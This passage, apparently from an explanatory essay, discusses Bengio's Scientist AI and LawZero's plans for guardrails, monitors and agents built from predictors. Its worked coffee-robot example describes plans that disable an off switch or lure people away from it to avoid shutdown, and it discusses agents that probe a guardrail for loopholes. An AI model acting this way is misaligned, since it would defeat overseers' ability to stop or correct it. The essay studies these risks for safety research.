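The dataset can contain the results of experiments, though, which weakens the objection. If researchers assign a drug to patients at random and record what happens, a predictor that reads the records gets the same causal evidence as the researchers without running the experiment itself. The objection is stronger when nobody has run the right experiment. The predictor then has to spread its probability over several causal explanations, and somebody else has to choose what to test next.

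Bengio and colleagues give that job to people or to the scaffold, which may search databases and use other tools. Training the predictor itself through such interaction would violate the conditions of the safety argument. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that probabilities are enough to design a good experiment. In the drug example, a trial with a 90 per cent chance of success under one theory and 30 per cent under the other would be more informative than one with a 60 per cent chance under both. Dividing the work this way may be slower than letting one system explore freely, which is a disadvantage in competition with other laboratories.

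The post also notes that an answer can be dangerous even if the system giving it has no goals. If asked how to cure cancer, Scientist AI might describe a plan that includes building an AI agent. The guardrail is supposed to withhold the answer if following it would probably cause harm, but this works only if the designers' definition of H covers that harm and the predictor forecasts it.

### Limits and tests

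LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the formal argument, says the argument covers only the risk of a predictor developing hidden goals. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or agents built on the predictor. For example, an honest predictor could tell a criminal which poison would work. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access, filter harmful questions, and stop users from asking what an expert would do in the user's place.

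The argument also does not show that the data contain enough information to reveal a hazard. If nobody has recorded that a new chemical is toxic, even the ideal posterior may assign a high probability to its being safe. Bengio and colleagues leave to later work what would happen if several predictors interacted, or if someone tampered with the data. Contextualization offers some protection against hostile text, because an instruction such as "ignore your rules" becomes a record that somebody wrote those words. It would offer much less protection against an attack on the sorting process.

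Choosing H is also difficult. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition of harm that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They think an imperfect definition is good enough here because only the guardrail and the analysis use H, and training never optimises for it. Lu and Bengio would add other, partly independent controls so that one mistake by the predictor need not be decisive.

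The 2026 paper contains no experiments on a trained Scientist AI, and its central claims about rarity remain untested. It suggests some fairly direct tests. Researchers could ask the model for the probability that a statement is true and the probability that a given person would assert it, then check that the answers differ where they should. They could rephrase or translate a question and see whether the answer changes. They could also train an existing language model further on contextualized data and compare its honesty with the original's, though the earlier training might have left it with drives that a network trained from random weights would not have.

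Be Giant reported in November 2026 that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' agents.

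## Building an agent from a predictor without goals

A predictor becomes part of an agent when a scaffold uses its predictions to choose actions. In the simplest version, the scaffold is a short program that lists possible plans, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve what the user wants, and carries out the plan with the highest probability. The scaffold adds the ranking and choosing that the predictor lacks, so the argument for instrumental convergence applies again.

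### Three plans for one cup of coffee

Suppose such a program runs Russell's coffee robot, with the usual 0.1 chance that someone will switch the robot off before it delivers the coffee. The designers define harm as the robot carrying on after someone presses the off switch that day. The program considers three plans.

| Plan | What the robot does | Chance of success | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
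| Ordinary | Leaves the switch alone and fetches the coffee | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Sabotage | Disables the switch, then fetches the coffee | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Cake | Announces free cake upstairs, then fetches the coffee while the office is empty | 0.97 | 0.005 |

Suppose the predictor's estimates are all correct. A program that chooses plans only by their chance of success picks sabotage. If the designers add a guardrail that blocks any plan with a chance of harm above 0.01, the program picks the cake plan instead. That plan leaves the switch working but hardly anyone around to press it, so the robot avoids shutdown in a way that barely counts as harm under the definition.

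Nothing in the predictor favours survival, and it would give the same estimates to a program whose goal was to keep the coffee from arriving. The pressure to avoid shutdown comes from searching for the plan with the highest chance of success. If the program instead took the first permitted plan with at least a 0.85 chance of success, and the ordinary plan was first on its list, it would fetch the coffee and leave everyone at their desks.

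Lowering the limit to 0.002 would also leave only the ordinary plan. But a program that compared a million plans might find one with a 0.96 chance of success and a 0.0015 chance of harm, which would pass. The program also ignores differences in the chance of harm below the limit. If the limit allowed both, it would accept a rise from 0.005 to 0.009 for the slightest gain in the chance of success.

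### What counts as harm

The designers could keep the limit and expand the definition of harm to include any case where someone would have switched the robot off but didn't get the chance. The cake plan's chance of harm would then rise to about 0.07, the difference between the two plans' chances of success. The guardrail would block the cake plan, and the robot would follow the ordinary one.

Bengio and colleagues give examples of definitions of harm that cover convergent goals directly. Under one, the system causes harm if it meaningfully reduces people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, for instance by copying its weights to an outside server or persuading operators to disable monitoring. Under another, it causes harm if it concentrates economic, computational or political resources in one actor beyond a set threshold.

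These definitions would block many of the plans people worry about, however useful the plans were, but they leave gaps. Emptying an office for ten minutes might not count as a meaningful reduction in people's control, and an agent that benefits from resources would have a reason to gather them up to the threshold.

LeCun's guardrail costs have similar gaps, but a predictor that understands language has an advantage over a simple judge. It can recognise that a definition has several possible readings and average over them. Suppose the predictor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the designers meant the broader definition of harm. Its estimate for the cake plan is then

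0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.07 = 0.0115

which is just over the limit. If it gave the broader reading less than about an 8 per cent chance, the plan would pass. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* proposes a more cautious rule, which applies the limit to the upper end of an uncertain estimate. If the estimate ranged from 0.005 to 0.07, the system would not go ahead with the cake plan by itself. It could abstain or defer the decision.

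Small risks also add up over an agent's many steps, as they do over a predictor's many answers. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the steps. To keep the total for a 100-step job at 0.01, each step's chance of harm could be at most about 0.0001, and a probability that small is hard to estimate reliably.

They add that an agent needs a cautious default action to take when the guardrail blocks a step. A predictor can decline to answer, but a robot that stops halfway down the stairs with a tray of hot coffee may be more dangerous than one that keeps walking.

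### LeCun's objection

LeCun thinks it is a mistake to start from a system without goals. In February 2026, he replied to Bengio, who had spoken at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in favour of AI that makes predictions without any goal. "I don't think any system can do anything useful without an objective," LeCun wrote, in a post reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom*.

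Bengio and LeCun agree that language models are unsafe but disagree about why. Bengio blames goals that the models pick up from human text and from rewards. LeCun says the models are unsafe because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote the text.

Bengio argues that people can use a predictor without goals to build an agent that has them. He hinted at this in an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, where he described non-agentic AI as a possible first step towards safe agents. He explained it more fully in an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. Bengio admitted that he could have communicated this better, because he had talked mostly about predictors while people were demanding agents.

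LeCun's claim is too strong if it covers systems that only inform people. A weather forecast is useful even though the forecasting program has no goal concerning the weather, because the people who read the forecast have objectives. He is right about systems that act. Bengio's agent, for example, would have an objective written into its scaffold.

Such an agent would look a lot like LeCun's. In both, a learned model predicts what would happen, an explicit objective scores the results, and guardrails rule some of them out. They differ mainly in how they recognise harm. LeCun relies on fixed costs and a trained critic, whereas Bengio would use a predictor that has never benefited from its answers. This could help detect harm in plans too complex for a simple judge, but even an accurate prediction of the cake plan's effects wouldn't block it if the definition of harm allowed them.

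### From guardrail to agent

Bengio's LawZero would first use the predictor as a guardrail around other companies' agents, then build an agent from the predictor itself.

The guardrail comes first because it needs only a forecast of harm and could reduce the danger while the rest of the work continues. In Lu and Bengio's example, an agent proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, to interrupt an essential service and to introduce a new weakness. The surrounding software can then allow the patch, add controls, ask for a revised plan, refer the decision to a person or fall back on a safer action.

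An agent asked to revise its plan may keep revising until it finds one whose harm the guardrail underestimates. In 2025, Sarah Ball, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a filter outside a model cannot always replace judgment within it.

Bengio takes a similar view of outside guardrails. He told 80,000 Hours that no guardrail will ever be perfect, and called the fully adversarial case "hopeless". An agent trained separately by reinforcement learning could learn from past rejections how the guardrail responds, then find a loophole, much as people find prompts that get round a chatbot's restrictions. Lu and Bengio suggest a silent monitor as partial protection. It would receive copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel and report separately to people, so the agent would get no direct feedback from it to learn from.

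In the second stage, Bengio would avoid the contest by training the agent and the guardrail together as one network. The network would estimate the probability of actions for the agent and the probability of harm for the guardrail, along with how reliable those estimates are. Training could then keep the agent from optimising too hard where the guardrail is unreliable, and the system could reject a plan when its estimate of harm was too uncertain.

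To choose actions, the scaffold would ask how likely each one is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. If success and harm are independent in the coffee example, the answers are:

Ordinary: 0.90 × 0.999 ≈ 0.899

Sabotage: 0.99 × 0.80 ≈ 0.792

Cake: 0.97 × 0.995 ≈ 0.965

Asking this question rules out sabotage even without a separate limit, but it still favours the cake plan. Joint training wouldn't change that, because the guardrail has correctly estimated the chance of what the designers defined as harm. Joint training is a promising way to deal with agents that exploit a guardrail's mistakes, but it doesn't help with agents that exploit a gap in the definition of harm.

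Bengio believes the mathematics behind the predictor's safety argument can be extended to the agent, though the published argument leaves this to future work. The agent would then have an exponentially small chance of achieving any harmful goal that a network with random weights could achieve only by extraordinary luck. The cake plan may not be difficult enough to qualify, since it needs only one message.

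The extension must address an apparent conflict with consequence-invariant training, which also rules out rewards based on predicted effects. Training a network to choose actions because their predicted results are good seems to break this rule, especially if the same network must also judge harm impartially.

One possible solution is to train the agent only on a question with a correct answer: given that the coffee arrived and no harm occurred, which plan did the robot follow? Suppose that in the records, robots followed the ordinary plan 99 times out of 100 and the cake plan once, and that the chances of success and harm are as before. The probability of the cake plan, given success without harm, is

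(0.01 × 0.965) / (0.99 × 0.899 + 0.01 × 0.965) ≈ 0.011

An agent that chose plans with these probabilities would try the cake plan about 1 per cent of the time, hardly more often than the robots in the records did. It would be much less likely to avoid shutdown than a program that always picked the highest-scoring plan.

This protection weakens as the task gets harder. If the ordinary plan succeeded only once in a thousand attempts, the same calculation would give the cake plan a probability of about 91 per cent. Most successes would come from unusual plans, so an agent that imitated successes would follow them too. The tasks people most want a very capable agent for are often those where ordinary methods seldom work.

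### The pressure to build agents

Developers could avoid these problems by selling only predictors. In a 2016 essay, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that they would not do so for long, because systems that only give advice tend to lose out to systems that act. Gwern's economic argument was that an adviser has to wait for a person to read and approve each suggestion, which is slow and expensive. Gwern also argued that an agent can become more intelligent by choosing what to look at, what to try and what to compute next.

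The economic argument has held up well. Lu and Bengio describe AI as moving from chatbots that answer one question at a time to agents that receive a goal and work out how to reach it. Bengio's own programme began with a predictor that would not be an agent, and it now also includes plans for an agent, partly because people want agents.

The argument about intelligence is harder to settle. It resembles the objection in *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* that a system that cannot act will fall behind systems that explore. Wiblin raised a more practical worry, that a system trained only to predict might struggle when used as an agent. A year or two before the interview, models knew a great deal but struggled to navigate a web page, and they needed a lot of extra training to become useful agents.

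Bengio replied that the predictor could learn practical skills from records of what agents did and what happened next. The records could come from people or from any AI system, so the predictor wouldn't have to act during training. For example, it could learn which button on a web page submits a form by reading thousands of records of people and programs pressing it.

This answer is good for skills that somebody has already practised, but weaker for new ones. In Bengio's plan, the predictor would receive new experience through later training or text added to its input, and he hopes to use continual-learning methods that other laboratories are developing. A rival that learns from its own actions as it works could improve faster.

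### Cost, speed and competition

Scientist AI would use the same kinds of network and optimisation methods as language models, and largely the same raw data. Bengio therefore expects training costs to be similar. But LawZero's safety guarantees require a network trained from random weights, so a company couldn't get them by adapting a model it already has.

Using the predictor as a guardrail would also mean training it in addition to the agent it watches. Wiblin estimated that this would roughly double computing costs if the two systems were equally capable, and Bengio agreed. Bengio also said that a guardrail might need less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm. That saving may be limited, since he warned in the same interview that an agent could defeat a less intelligent monitor.

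An agent built from the predictor would probably need as much computing power as the best existing models, which LawZero can't afford. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80000_Hours, 2026), a summary of the interview, puts the cost of a frontier-scale model in the billions of dollars, while LawZero hopes to raise hundreds of millions with government help. The summary also reports that critics doubt the approach would be technically sound in practice and worry that it could arrive too late to matter because other systems are advancing quickly.

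Because of the time pressure, Bengio proposes releasing useful systems before the theory fully applies to them. An early guardrail might not meet all the conditions of the safety argument, but he thinks it would still improve on current monitors. Wiblin saw some value even in a less intelligent monitor, because it would be an independent judge. He understood that Anthropic was using its Mythos model to monitor Mythos, but a company that doesn't trust a model has little reason to trust that model to monitor itself.

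Independence is an advantage, but it doesn't settle how to divide limited time and money. Wiblin described why some researchers prefer to improve existing systems. If simple repairs could cut the risk of disaster from 50 to 10 per cent, they would achieve four times as much as removing the remaining 10 per cent. Bengio answered that people should pursue both, because he finds even a 1 per cent risk unacceptable and his project would cost a fraction of what companies spend now. His answer is reasonable as long as the two efforts don't compete for the same researchers and computers.

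Companies would be more willing to switch if honesty also made AI more capable, and Bengio thinks it might. Having the predictor check each statement in its reasoning could catch errors that stay hidden in a language model's written reasoning. Wiblin was sceptical, because companies would presumably be investing in the approach if it worked better. Bengio said companies were too absorbed in short-term competition to consider a different method, and that he hadn't yet published the mathematics.

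LawZero plans to test this on a small scale. It would train models with fewer than about 10 billion weights from scratch, then compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It would also check whether retraining existing open-weight models on the new objective makes them less capable.

Those comparisons would help settle the dispute about capability, but they wouldn't show how an agent built on the predictor handles shutdown. To test that, researchers could give the agent a series of jobs and a working off switch, and let it propose thousands of plans for each job. They could then count how often it chose a plan that kept people away from the switch, and check whether this happened more often with longer searches or harder jobs.
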